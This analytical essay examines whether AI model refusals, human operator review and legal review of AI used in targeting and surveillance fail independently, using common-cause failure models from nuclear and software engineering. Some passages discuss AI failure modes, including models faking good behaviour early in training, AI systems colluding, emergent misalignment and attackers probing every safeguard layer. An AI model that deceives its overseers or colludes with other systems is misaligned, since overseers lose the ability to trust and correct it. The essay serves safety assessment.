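# Do model refusals, operator review and legal review fail independently?

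## The three layers and the claim that they are independent

Organisations that use AI in sensitive work, such as intelligence analysis or the choice of military targets, usually name at least three safeguards: the model refuses some requests, staff check its output before anyone acts on it, and lawyers judge whether the system or a particular use of it is lawful. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), for example, cites the company's filters, cleared staff in the loop, contract terms and existing law. The idea is that if one safeguard misses a problem, another should catch it.

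How much protection the safeguards provide together depends on which cases each one lets through. Safety engineers call each safeguard a layer. A layer misses when it lets through a case it should have stopped, and a joint miss occurs when all the layers miss the same case. Two layers fail independently if a miss by one doesn't change the probability of a miss by the other. A false report that the model, the staff and the lawyers all believe would break that condition, because it could get past all three layers at once. Nuclear and software engineers call this common-cause failure and have worked on it for decades.

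### What each layer does

Model refusal comes mostly from training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and further training makes the first model more likely to give answers with high predicted ratings. If raters consistently rate refusals of harmful requests highly, the model becomes more likely to refuse them. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces some or all of the human ratings with ratings from another model, which applies a written set of principles. Many developers also run filters, which are separate programs that score a request or an answer and block it if the score is above a threshold.

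Refusal training and filters work on what reaches the model: the request, any standing instructions and any attached documents. The developer controls the training and usually the filters, although a customer may negotiate looser settings. A miss is an answer or action that the model should have declined. The opposite error is refusing a harmless request, and a developer who makes a filter less sensitive to avoid such refusals will normally get more misses.

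Operator review begins after the model answers. A member of staff reads the output, compares it with the underlying material if time and access allow, and accepts, corrects or rejects it. The deploying organisation decides how many people check, how long they get and who can overrule them. Israel's Lavender system, which marks suspected members of armed groups in Gaza as possible targets, has several stages of review on paper. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026), analysts examine whether each person is a lawful target, senior intelligence officers make the final choice, and other staff decide when, where and by what means to attack. A miss at this layer is an approval that the reviewer should have withheld.

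Safety documents tend to assume that this layer works. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) on whether its models could covertly pursue their own aims. Part of the argument assumed that staff would oversee AI systems at least as well as firms oversee human employees. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that this baseline is "asserted, not demonstrated", and cites the CrowdStrike outage and the trading losses at Knight Capital and Société Générale as severe harms that happened under ordinary oversight.

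Legal review takes several forms, and they differ more from one another than the shared name suggests.

The weapons review is the most formal kind of legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty with more than 170 parties, requires it. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) notes in its guide to these reviews that the article does not specify how to conduct them. A standing committee or a single official can do so. In Buchan's reading, software that helps to pick targets is a means of warfare and needs a review even if humans make the final decision. The United States, which is not a party to the protocol, conducts reviews as a matter of policy and limits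 them to weapons and weapon systems.

An Article 36 reviewer tests the system against the law alone, leaving out ethics, policy and efficiency, and considers its normal or expected use, leaving out possible misuse. The reviewer may approve the system, reject it or approve it with conditions. Buchan imagines an armed autonomous vehicle that tells soldiers from civilians reliably at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less reliably otherwise. The reviewer could give commanders a checklist of those conditions. A miss is an approval of something the law forbids, or an approval without a restriction the law requires. Fewer than 20 countries are known to carry out these reviews, mostly in secret, and in a state that does none, the layer's miss rate is 100%. Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues add in *(Ir-)Responsible by Design* that the reviews vary considerably in rigour.

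Review of particular operations is a separate task. The U.S. Air Force's *Integration of Legal Support in the Air Operations Center* assigns military lawyers, called judge advocates, to examine proposed targets, tactics and weapons. When a target appears at short notice, the lawyer must advise at once, considering among other things whether the target data are sufficient and accurate. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Advice in Modern Aerial Warfare* recounts that in Vietnam, commanders locked lawyers out of the rooms where targeting decisions took place. Even when lawyers are consulted, the commander decides whether to strike, so an unlawful strike can go ahead because the lawyer saw no problem or because the commander overruled a correct objection. Both count as misses by the legal review layer, because it did not stop the strike.

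In a company, the nearest equivalent is compliance counsel, the in-house lawyers who check a planned use against statutes, regulators' rules and the firm's contracts. They answer to the management whose plans they assess, and management can often accept a legal risk they have pointed out. They fail when they clear a use that breaks a statute, a regulator's rule or a contract.

These differences complicate the use of a single miss rate. The model, the staff and the operational lawyer each judge an individual request or strike, whereas a weapons review happens once or a few times in a system's life. If weapons reviewers wrongly pass a system, their review stops none of the harmful uses that the approval covers. Comparing the layers therefore requires a common unit, most naturally the single use, and counting every use the weapons review wrongly allowed as one of its misses.

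### Defence in depth and the product rule

Stacking safeguards is called defence in depth. The term comes from the First World War, when the French and German armies replaced a single front line with deep systems of connected trenches and strong points, and it later passed into nuclear safety. *Defense in depth*, a page by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes "multiple independent and redundant layers of defense", so that nobody relies exclusively on any one of them. One definition that the NRC has collected covers organisational and behavioural safeguards as well as equipment, so the idea can also apply to analysts and lawyers. But the NRC page makes independence a requirement, and adding layers does not make them independent.

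The best-known illustration of this idea is the Swiss cheese model, from James Reason, a psychologist who studied accidents. Each layer is a slice of cheese, and the holes are the conditions under which it fails. An accident happens only when holes in every slice line up. The model shows why imperfect layers are still worth having, but it doesn't specify how often the holes line up.

The usual answer is the product rule. If layers fail independently, the probability that all of them miss a case is the product of their separate miss rates. Take three layers that each miss 10% of harmful cases:

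0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Out of 1,000 harmful cases, the model lets through 100. The staff catch 90 of those and the lawyers catch nine of the remaining ten, which leaves one. The staff miss 10% of all harmful cases, but the calculation depends on their conditional miss rate, which is the share they miss of the 100 cases the model has already missed. The calculation assumes independence, which means that this rate is also 10%. Suppose instead that those 100 cases are hard for anyone to spot, and that the staff miss half of them and the lawyers miss half of the 50 that remain. Then 25 cases get through. If the three layers always fail together, all 100 get through, and the joint miss rate is 10%, the same as for one layer alone.

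So three layers with the same individual miss rates can differ a hundredfold in how many cases they jointly let through. The joint miss rate can also fall below the product of the individual rates. If each layer misses a different 10% of cases, no case gets past all three. An organisation would aim for this if it chose each safeguard to catch what the others miss.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the product rule for AI safeguards and says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". The conditional miss rate provides a way to measure that worth, as the share of cases a layer catches among those that got past all the others. By that measure, a layer with an excellent record on ordinary cases may be worth very little.

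### Separate organisations can still miss the same cases

People who call the layers independent often mean that they are organisationally separate, not that their failures are statistically independent. The model comes from one company, the analysts work for an agency and the lawyers report to someone other than the analysts' chief. Rules protect this separation. US law forbids Defense Department officials from interfering with the independent legal advice of the services' senior lawyers. A state that buys a weapon must do its own Article 36 review and may not simply adopt the seller's view of the weapon's legality. But the separation is often partial. Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding Military Lawyers* (2026) explains that judge advocates are commissioned officers who serve in the branches they advise.

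Organisational independence prevents one cause of joint failure, a superior who can pressure every party. The parties can still rely on the same information, have similar training and find the same cases hard. For example, the buyer's lawyers may reach their own conclusion about a weapon but still need the manufacturer's engineers to explain how it works.

The classic warning against assuming independence comes from N-version programming, in which separate software teams write the same program from one specification in the hope that a bug in one version will not appear in the others. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in the 1980s, the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) attributes this to people with similar training making similar mistakes on the same difficult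 parts of the problem.

Layers can tend to miss the same cases even without similar training. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) recounts how Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed that it is enough for some cases to be harder than others. In an invented example with 1,000 harmful cases, 800 are easy, and each of three layers misses 1% of them. The other 200 are hard, and each layer misses 46% of them. Each layer therefore misses 100 cases, or 10% of the total. Even if the layers work in complete isolation and their results on any given case are independent, all three will miss about 19 of the same cases, almost all of them hard. The product rule predicts one.

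Conversely, two colleagues in one office may have almost unrelated misses if one checks dates and the other checks identities. An organisation chart is therefore weak evidence for or against independence. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes layered legal safeguards for AI systems, treats separate organisations as only one kind of difference and also calls for different mechanisms and models. That approach seems right, but how well the combination works needs to be measured.

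### The case for independence

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) makes a serious argument that a model and a person will tend to miss different things. It responds to a test of whether AI models recognise hazards in scientific laboratories. The test's designers had judged current models unsafe for deployment because none passed a 70% accuracy threshold. Radpour argues that the right measure is how many hazards the researcher and the model both overlook, not the model's accuracy alone.

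It is well documented that people become less attentive over a long shift, overlook obvious things while concentrating on something else, and come to accept small violations as normal after months without an accident. A language model does not get tired or grow used to a risky routine over months. Even a mediocre checker can be very useful if it misses different hazards from the researcher. If a researcher spots 80% of hazards and a model spots 70%, Radpour computes that 6% get past both (0.2 × 0.3). For an exhausted researcher on a night shift who spots only half, the same model reduces missed hazards from 50% to 15%.

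The 6% comes from the product rule, though, and Radpour did not measure how much the misses overlap. With those two detection rates, the joint miss rate could be anywhere from zero to 20%, and at 20% the model adds nothing. Radpour also cites clinical research in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. That reduction is a little under half, whereas the laboratory calculation assumes the model catches 70% of the errors the human misses. The comparison is loose, since the clinical systems may have been less accurate and doctors may have ignored good advice, but it suggests some caution about reading the projected figures as forecasts.

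The order of work matters more. Radpour's model examines a laboratory that the researcher is also examining. In operator review, the person checks the model's output and may start from its answer. Radpour concedes that errors are most dangerous when they become correlated, for instance when people defer uncritically to a wrong answer. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes the person's errors match the model's, while the argument relies on those errors being different.

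The argument also doesn't cover all three layers, because it only gives a reason to expect different errors from a model and a human. Analysts and lawyers are both human, and both can get tired or come to treat a risky practice as routine, so any independence between operator review and legal review needs another basis. Their different tasks may provide one, since the analyst checks whether the identification is right and the lawyer checks whether the strike is permitted, but these tasks overlap in practice. An article in the Israeli legal journal JUSTICE describes legal advisers who verify the factual claims behind a proposed target as well as the law, so they could either catch the analysts' factual errors or repeat them.

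### Shared failure modes among training methods

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether the techniques that developers use, or propose to use, to make models behave well fail independently. A single technique with a 1% chance of failure leaves a 1% chance of disaster. Ten techniques that each have a 10% chance of failure leave a chance of one in ten billion if they fail independently. If the ten always fail together, the chance is 10%, ten times higher than with the single technique.

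To see which picture is nearer the truth, they compare seven techniques. Besides RLHF and RLAIF, these are:

- weak-to-strong training, in which a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model
- debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a human judge
- representation engineering, which finds and alters the internal activity that corresponds to concepts such as honesty
- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals
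- iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs and then trains a stronger model on the combined result.

They assess these techniques against seven failure modes, meaning conditions under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. Safety may require developers to sacrifice more performance than they will accept. Capabilities may become extreme or jump suddenly. Models may learn early in training to fake good behaviour. Several AI systems may collude. Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, may make a model misbehave broadly, which is called emergent misalignment. Checking a task may be nearly as hard as doing it. A model may carry the wrong lesson from its training into new situations. In the table, "yes" means that the technique is exposed to that failure mode.

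| Technique | Cost of safety | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard to check | Wrong lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
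| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

RLAIF and weak-to-strong training have identical rows in the table, and RLHF differs from them only on collusion. Dung and Mai attribute this similarity to a shared development process. All three methods adjust a model that has already learned most of its abilities from a huge body of text, and they assume that judging an answer is easier than producing one. They are also cheap and readily available, so a developer who combines them gets much less variety than the number of techniques implies. Debate and representation engineering make a better pair, because only the last condition in the table clearly defeats both.

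Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and highly uncertain. They reasoned from the literature, ran no experiments, and say that neither list is exhaustive. Some entries are debatable. For example, the table marks iterated amplification as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but they write in the accompanying text that AIs working on separate sub-tasks may be prone to both. The table also doesn't include probabilities. When a failure mode shared by two techniques occurs, both might fail nearly every time or only one time in twenty. The table is a reason to doubt the one-in-ten-billion figure, but this evidence doesn't support a replacement figure.

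A commenter on *Plans to build AGI with nuclear reactor-like safety lack*, an article about the paper, raised the more basic objection that an intelligent adversary can make otherwise unrelated failures coincide. OscarD (2025), in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, makes a similar point about attackers who probe every layer and target its weakest spot. The objection is strong when someone is trying to get a forbidden use approved. A joint miss rate measured on ordinary cases will then be too low, because the attacker picks the cases. The objection is weaker for uses that go wrong through haste or honest error, because no one is searching for weaknesses.

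The larger limitation is that the comparison covers only the first of the three layers, model refusal, because every technique in the table shapes the model itself. Dung and Mai deliberately exclude monitoring, safety evaluations and governance controls, and so also exclude the analyst who approves an output and the lawyer who clears its use. They suggest that such safeguards are promising additions because they work so differently from training. That is a reasonable expectation, but their paper does not test it.

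## How common-cause failure is modelled

Engineers have several ways to calculate how often safeguards that are not independent fail together. Most come from nuclear power, where a reactor has two or more emergency pumps and the plant operator needs to know the chance that none of them will start. Others come from software engineering and the study of human error. Some formulas describe a single cause that affects every safeguard, some describe cases that are hard for every safeguard, and some describe how one person's mistake affects the next person's work. Model refusal, operator review and legal review could miss the same case in any of these ways.

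### Root causes and coupling factors

NUREG/CR-5485, the US nuclear regulator's 1998 guidelines, splits a common-cause failure into two parts. The root cause is the most basic reason for the failure, which engineers would have to correct to stop it happening again. The coupling factor is whatever the components share that exposes them all to that cause. Suppose a maintenance manual lists the wrong grease and two pumps seize. The root cause is the error in the manual, and the coupling factor is that one crew services both pumps from that manual. If another crew had serviced the second pump from a different manual, the error would have disabled only one pump.

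The guidelines' examples of coupling factors include design, hardware, function, installation, maintenance and environment. AI safeguards have equivalents. Suppose an informant's report names the wrong man, and the AI model, the analyst and the lawyer all work from it. The false report is the root cause, and the shared case file is the coupling factor. The agency could vet its informants better to address the root cause, or give the lawyer a second source to weaken the coupling. Coupling factors are usually easier to find in advance, because an organisation can list what its layers share without guessing what will go wrong.

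Engineers group components that have the same coupling factors and apply a common-cause formula to the whole group. Choosing the group takes judgement, and the NRC has warned that uncertainty at this stage can lead analysts to overestimate the potential for common-cause failure.

Analysts can model some shared dependencies directly. *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly, 2012), a paper on estimating human error in nuclear plants, explains that if two systems rely on one piece of equipment, analysts can include that equipment in the calculation as an event with its own probability. They use common-cause formulas for the remaining dependencies, such as a shared design or maintenance routine. Similarly, if every layer consults one watchlist, analysts can include the watchlist's error rate in the calculation.

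### The beta factor

The simplest common-cause formula uses one extra number. Suppose a component fails with probability p, and a share β of its failures comes from common causes. It then fails from a common cause with probability βp and for reasons of its own with probability (1 − β)p. Two identical components both fail if the common cause occurs or if each happens to fail on its own:

joint failure = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

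If p is 0.001 and β is 0.1, the formula gives about one joint failure in 10,000 attempts, whereas the product rule gives one in a million. Nearly all of the joint failures come from the first term, so the result for reliable equipment depends heavily on β.

Safety engineers still use the method widely. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies it to AI systems that audit other AI systems. The paper reports that the expected beta factors under the international standard IEC 61508 are roughly 0.005 to 0.05 for programmable electronics of diverse design.

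Engineers developed the beta factor for identical components, such as two pumps of the same make, but the three layers are not identical. Suppose an AI model misses 20% of harmful cases, the staff miss 5%, and a common cause makes both miss the same 2%. That cause accounts for 10% of the AI model's misses and 40% of the staff's, so each layer needs its own beta factor.

The basic formula also assumes that every common cause disables the whole group. Pressure from a commander might affect the analysts and the lawyers but not a filter that the developer controls. Two later methods allow for partial failures of this kind. The alpha factor model sorts failure events by how many components each one disabled, and the multiple Greek letter model adds factors for the chance that a cause affecting two components also affects a third. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook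 for its risk analysts, covers both alongside the beta factor. Both methods need more data, though, and their standard versions still assume that the components are alike.

### Correlation and bounds

Correlation is a more natural way to model two layers with different miss rates. If each layer scores 1 on every case it misses and 0 on every other case, its average score is its miss rate. The product of the two layers' scores is 1 only when both miss, so the average product across all cases is the joint miss rate.

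In general, the average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance. The covariance is the correlation, ρ, multiplied by the two standard deviations, and a score that equals 1 with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). For layers A and B, with miss rates pA and pB, this gives:

joint miss = pA pB + ρ√(pA(1 − pA) pB(1 − pB))

When ρ is zero, the formula reduces to the product rule. For two layers that each miss 10%, it gives a joint miss rate of 0.01 + 0.09ρ. Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles that rate, from 1% to 1.9%, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 5.5%.

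If nobody has measured ρ, the individual miss rates still set limits. Two layers can't jointly miss more cases than the better layer misses alone, and their misses must overlap if the two rates add up to more than 100%:

max(0, pA + pB − 1) ≤ joint miss ≤ min(pA, pB)

These bounds give the range of zero to 20% for Radpour's laboratory researcher and AI model. With three layers, the combined miss rate is at most the lowest of the three individual rates and at least their sum minus 2, or zero if that is negative. For three layers that each miss 10%, the limits are zero and 10%, the two extremes described earlier. If an organisation publishes only the individual rates, the combined rate could be anywhere in that range.

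The bounds also limit ρ. If one layer misses 20% of cases and the other misses 5%, the joint miss rate cannot exceed 5%, so the correlation cannot exceed about 0.46. Someone who enters 0.7 to represent strong dependence will get a joint miss rate of 7.1%, which is more than the better layer misses.

Pairwise correlations don't determine how often all three layers miss the same case. That rate also depends on why the layers fail together, so two three-layer systems with the same pairwise correlations can have different joint miss rates.

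### One shared cause and three layers

The common-shock model makes a definite assumption about why. In each harmful case, a shared cause strikes with probability γ, and then every layer misses. If it doesn't strike, each layer misses independently with probability q. A single layer's miss rate is therefore:

p = γ + (1 − γ)q

and the probability that all of k layers miss is:

joint miss = γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ

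Take three layers that each miss 10% of harmful cases, and suppose, purely for illustration, that a shared cause strikes in 2% of them. The first equation gives q = (0.10 − 0.02) / 0.98, or about 0.082. The beta factor is γ/p, which is 0.2. The joint miss rate is:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³ ≈ 0.0205, or 2.05%.

All three layers miss about 205 of every 10,000 harmful cases, or about 2%. This is about twenty times the 0.1% that the product rule gives. The shared cause accounts for 200 of these misses and coincidence for about five.

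Each successive check misses a larger share of the harmful cases that reach it. The AI model lets through 1,000 of the 10,000 cases, or 10%. The staff miss about 265 of those, or 27%, although they miss only 10% of harmful cases overall. The lawyers then miss 205 of the remaining 265, or 77%. If tested on a random sample of harmful cases, the lawyers would still catch 90%.

The results change quickly with γ, even though every layer in the table below misses 10% of cases throughout.

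| Shared cause strikes in | Beta factor | All three layers miss | Multiple of the independent figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of cases | 0 | 0.10% | 1 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.20% | 2 |
| 0.5% | 0.05 | 0.59% | 6 |
| 2% | 0.2 | 2.05% | 20 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 5.01% | 50 |
| 10% | 1 | 10% | 100 |

A beta factor of 0.05 is at the top of the expected range for diverse electronics in IEC 61508. Even this value would make the joint miss rate about six times the independent figure.

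Adding layers of the same kind hardly helps. In the 2% example, a fourth layer with the same miss rate and the same exposure to the shared cause would reduce the joint miss rate from 2.05% to 2.00%. Halving q for the original three layers instead, perhaps through better training, would reduce it to 2.01%, while halving only γ would reduce it to 1.05%. An organisation in this position would do better to give one reviewer a separate source of information than to hire more reviewers who read the same file.

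In practice, a shared cause may not defeat every layer every time. A false report might fool an analyst only nine times in ten, and it might reach only two of the layers. When there are several shared causes, Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that they occur independently, so if two causes each occur in 1% of cases, at least one occurs in 1.99%. They acknowledge that this overstates γ when two shared components fail through the same mechanism.

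### Cases that are hard for everyone

The common-shock model leaves out joint misses that happen without a shared cause, because some cases are harder than others. For example, an AI model, an analyst and a lawyer might separately miss a request that is harmful only because of an obscure fact about the person it concerns.

The best-known evidence is the N-version programming experiment mentioned earlier. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, had students at two American universities write 27 versions of one program from the same specification, without working together. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a possible missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million randomly generated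 inputs and compared its answers with a reference program's.

Individually, the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight versions failed. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that joint failures would have occurred on only about 127 inputs, roughly a tenth as many.

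For sets of three versions, the gap is much wider. The average version failed on about 700 of the million inputs. The published counts imply that three versions chosen at random would all fail on about one input in a million, whereas the product rule predicts about one in six billion. The joint failure rate is therefore more than 600 times lower than the average version's failure rate, but about 7,000 times higher than the product rule predicts.

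Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced the failures to particular faults in the code. Some programmers had made the same mistake, such as comparing the cosines of two angles when limited precision required comparing the angles themselves. Others had made different mistakes that caused their programs to fail on the same difficult inputs. The paper concludes that small changes in working conditions, such as using different programming languages, would probably not prevent many of these joint failures.

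The figures come from students writing one program in the 1980s, so they don't support applying the factor of ten, let alone 7,000, to analysts and lawyers. The study is still relevant because people who never communicated, and whose individual work was excellent, failed on the same inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that the question is topical again in software, because language models have made extra versions cheap to produce and people have started experimenting with them.

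Eckhardt and Lee had published a mathematical explanation in 1985. They defined a difficulty function, θ(x), as the probability that a version written by a randomly chosen programmer fails on input x. The average of θ over all inputs is the ordinary failure rate, p. Two versions written separately both fail on input x with probability θ(x)², and averaging that over all inputs gives:

joint failure = p² + Var(θ)

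Var(θ), the variance of the difficulty, measures how much difficulty differs from input to input. A variance can't be negative, so separately written versions can at best match the product rule's prediction, and only if every input is equally hard. In the earlier example of 800 easy cases and 200 hard ones, the variance is 0.0324, so two layers that each miss 10% of cases would both miss 4.24% of them, instead of the 1% the product rule predicts.

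Models based on varying difficulty and on a shared cause can fit the same data for two layers but imply different miss rates for three. In the common-shock example above, any two layers jointly miss 2.65% of cases. If there were no shared cause and difficulty varied smoothly, by just enough to produce the same 2.65%, all three layers would jointly miss about 1.0% of cases, half the three-layer rate in the common-shock example. Each further layer would lower that rate again, whereas under the common-shock model it can never fall below γ.

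Ghanem and Al-Bander find a larger gap when reviewers' misses have a correlation of about 0.44. With nine reviewers who each miss 10%, the common-shock model gives a joint miss rate of 4.64%, while a model with smoothly varying difficulty gives 0.94%. They conclude that pairwise data can only put an upper limit on the share of cases that every reviewer is certain to miss. The 2.05% in the worked example is therefore at the pessimistic end of what its pairwise figures allow. Even 1.0% is ten times the figure under independence.

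### When different methods help

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that a single difficulty function applies to every version. That suits programmers with similar training who are working from one specification, but it suits an AI filter and a military lawyer less well. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the theory in 1989 by giving each method its own difficulty function. If method A fails on input x with probability θA(x) and method B with probability θB(x), then:

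joint failure = pA pB + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one are easy for the other, and both methods then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose half of all harmful cases involve a mistaken identity and half involve a subtle legal restriction. Analysts miss 2% of the identity cases and 18% of the legal ones, and for lawyers these rates are reversed. Each group misses 10% overall, so the product rule gives a joint miss rate of 1%. The actual rate is 0.02 × 0.18, or 0.36%, because every case is easy for one of the two groups.

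This is the strongest theoretical reason to combine an AI model, staff and lawyers, since their methods differ far more than those of two programmers. But a small number of cases that are hard for both groups can undo the benefit. Suppose 5% of the harmful cases now involve a convincing forgery that analysts and lawyers each miss 80% of the time, while the two groups keep their opposite strengths and the same miss rates on the other 95%. Each group's overall miss rate rises to 13.5%. If the groups failed independently, the product rule would give a joint miss rate of 1.8%. The actual rate is 3.5%, and forgeries account for about nine in ten of the joint misses.

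Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, draw a similar lesson from their work on critical systems such as flight controls. They have little doubt that diverse components improve reliability but think it is very difficult to establish by how much. A diverse backup, they write, "probably increases safety significantly, but not so much confidence in assurance". An organisation may be right to add legal review to operator review and still have no basis for claiming a particular figure for how often both will miss the same problem.

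### When one person checks after another

The difficulty formulas assume that the layers work separately on each case. But when a lawyer knows that the analysts have approved a target, a mistake by the analysts may make a mistake by the lawyer more likely.

The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), set out by Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann in a 1983 handbook for nuclear plants, has formulas for dependence between tasks. Boring (2015), in *A dynamic approach to modeling dependence between Human Failure Events*, explains that THERP distinguishes two kinds. Dependence is direct when the outcome of one task affects the next, and indirect when something else, such as stress, affects both. Either kind can be negative, so that a failure in one task makes success in the next more likely. The standard formulas cover only positive dependence.

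An analyst using THERP starts with p, the probability that the second person would fail if the two tasks were independent, and picks one of five levels of dependence. The formula for that level gives the probability that the second person fails given that the first has failed.

| Dependence | Conditional miss rate | Value when p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 10% |
| Low | (1 + 19p) / 20 | 14.5% |
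| Moderate | (1 + 6p) / 7 | 22.9% |
| High | (1 + p) / 2 | 55% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% |

Each formula is a weighted average of p and 1 (certain failure). The weight on certain failure is 1/20 at low dependence, 1/7 at moderate dependence and 1/2 at high dependence. If both people have the same miss rate, this weight equals the correlation ρ. In the common-shock example, the correlation between any two layers is about 0.18, slightly above moderate dependence.

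Suppose each layer would miss 10% of cases on its own, the staff depend moderately on the AI model, and the lawyers depend highly on the staff. The joint miss rate is:

0.1 × 0.229 × 0.55 ≈ 0.0126, or 1.26%.

That is nearly 13 times the independent figure. The calculation applies THERP to an AI model in the first layer, although THERP describes people. It also assumes that the lawyers' 55% applies to cases that both earlier layers missed, which may be harder than the cases that only the staff missed.

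Dependence raises the joint miss rate by a larger factor when the individual checks are good. If three people would each miss only 0.1% of cases on their own, the product rule gives one joint miss in a billion. With low dependence at both steps, the figure is about 2.6 in a million, or roughly 2,600 times as high. The low-dependence formula never gives a conditional miss rate below 5%, however small the individual miss rate is.

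That 5% and the weights for the other levels did not come from data. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, note that the handbook gave no documented basis for the values and recommended revising them once data became available. More than forty years later, analysts still use them unchanged. Yang and Park replace the five levels with a sliding scale from 0% to 100% and estimate where a pair of actions falls on it from how often the second fails after the first has failed.

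The data come from student operators who raised the power of a simulated reactor from 2% to 50%. The paper lists eight pairs of actions, with estimated dependence ranging from about 20% to 100%. THERP's low, moderate and high levels correspond to 5%, 14% and 50%, so even the paper's lowest estimate is above THERP's moderate level.

The estimates are too fragile to replace the old values yet. Each rests on 12 to 16 trials and only one or two joint failures. Yang and Park also had to assume how often students would fail an action if nothing before it affected the outcome. They used 0.1%, a figure from another method, because errors in their own data might already reflect earlier errors. But students failed one of the listed actions in about a third of trials, and using that rate instead would cut the estimated dependence for the first listed pair from 53% to about 30%. Some of the apparent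 dependence may simply reflect students' difficulty with the simulator.

A regression in the same paper unexpectedly showed that dependence was about 28 percentage points higher when two actions involved different kinds of mental work, such as gathering information and then carrying out a step. Yang and Park suggest that such actions may be successive phases of a single task. If so, giving fact-finding to analysts and legal judgement to lawyers would not be enough to separate their errors, because the lawyers might build on the analysts' conclusion. In the experiment, however, the same student performed both actions, which probably made the dependence stronger than it would be between two professions.

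Researchers also disagree about whether THERP's levels suit dependence between whole tasks. Boring notes that the handbook applied them to small steps within one task, whereas analysts now routinely apply them between whole tasks. Whaley and Kelly argue that whole tasks are usually independent, and that an analyst should assume dependence only when there is a specific reason to. The reason they consider most important is a mistaken understanding of the situation that persists from one task to the next.

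On that view, it matters why the first person failed. An analyst who wrongly believes that a house is a command post, and writes the file accordingly, may well make the lawyer more likely to misjudge the case, while one who understands the case correctly but clicks "approve" by accident does not. Whaley and Kelly add that a different crew or a long gap in time does not guarantee independence, because an organisation's culture can sustain the same mistaken belief. New information from any source can break the dependence, but only if it changes the second person's understanding.

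## When the model's rules, the contract and the lawyers rely on one reading of the law

One mistaken legal opinion can also cause legal review, operator review and model refusals to fail together. Suppose an agency's chief lawyer wrongly concludes that the agency may buy phone location records from a data broker and use AI to trace people's movements without a warrant. The lawyers who handle individual requests apply that opinion. Managers tell the analysts that the searches are lawful, so the analysts check names and dates but don't question the search itself. The contract with the AI developer allows any lawful use, and if the developer has written the model's rules to match the contract, the model complies too.

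The opinion is the root cause here. The coupling factor is that every layer defines forbidden use as unlawful use and relies on the same office's reading of the law. A filter and a lawyer work differently, but if both apply that office's answer and it is wrong, they will make the same mistake. A developer could weaken the coupling by forbidding a specific act, such as tracing the movements of people inside the United States. That rule would apply whatever the chief lawyer decided, although somebody would still have to judge whether a particular search counted as tracing.

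### Lawful uses that cause harm

The chief lawyer might also be right. US agencies have argued that they need no warrant for data that anyone can buy, and if that is the law, a lawyer who clears the search has made no mistake. The search may still seriously harm people whose movements the agency traces. Legal review can't stop that harm however careful the lawyers are, so it isn't a layer of protection against it. A lawyer may advise that a lawful plan is unwise, but the client can legally ignore that advice.

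AI probably makes such uses more common. Following thousands of people through purchased records used to take more staff than most agencies could spare, so legislators had little reason to forbid it. In a brief to a US appeals court, the civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT (2026) describe how much data the Pentagon and other agencies collect and the dangers of applying AI tools to it. The AI developer Anthropic similarly argued in contract talks with the Pentagon that AI makes surveillance possible in ways that "existing law was not written to address", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

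In an invented example, 800 of 1,000 harmful uses are unlawful and 200 are lawful. The model, the staff and the lawyers each independently miss 10% of the unlawful uses, so about one gets past all three. The lawyers let through all 200 lawful uses. If the model and the staff each independently miss 10% of those, two get through. But if the developer has told the model to allow whatever is lawful, the model stops none of them and 20 get through. If the staff also treat legality as the test, all 200 get through.

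An audit that measured only how often the lawyers failed to spot unlawful uses would find the same 10% miss rate in every version.

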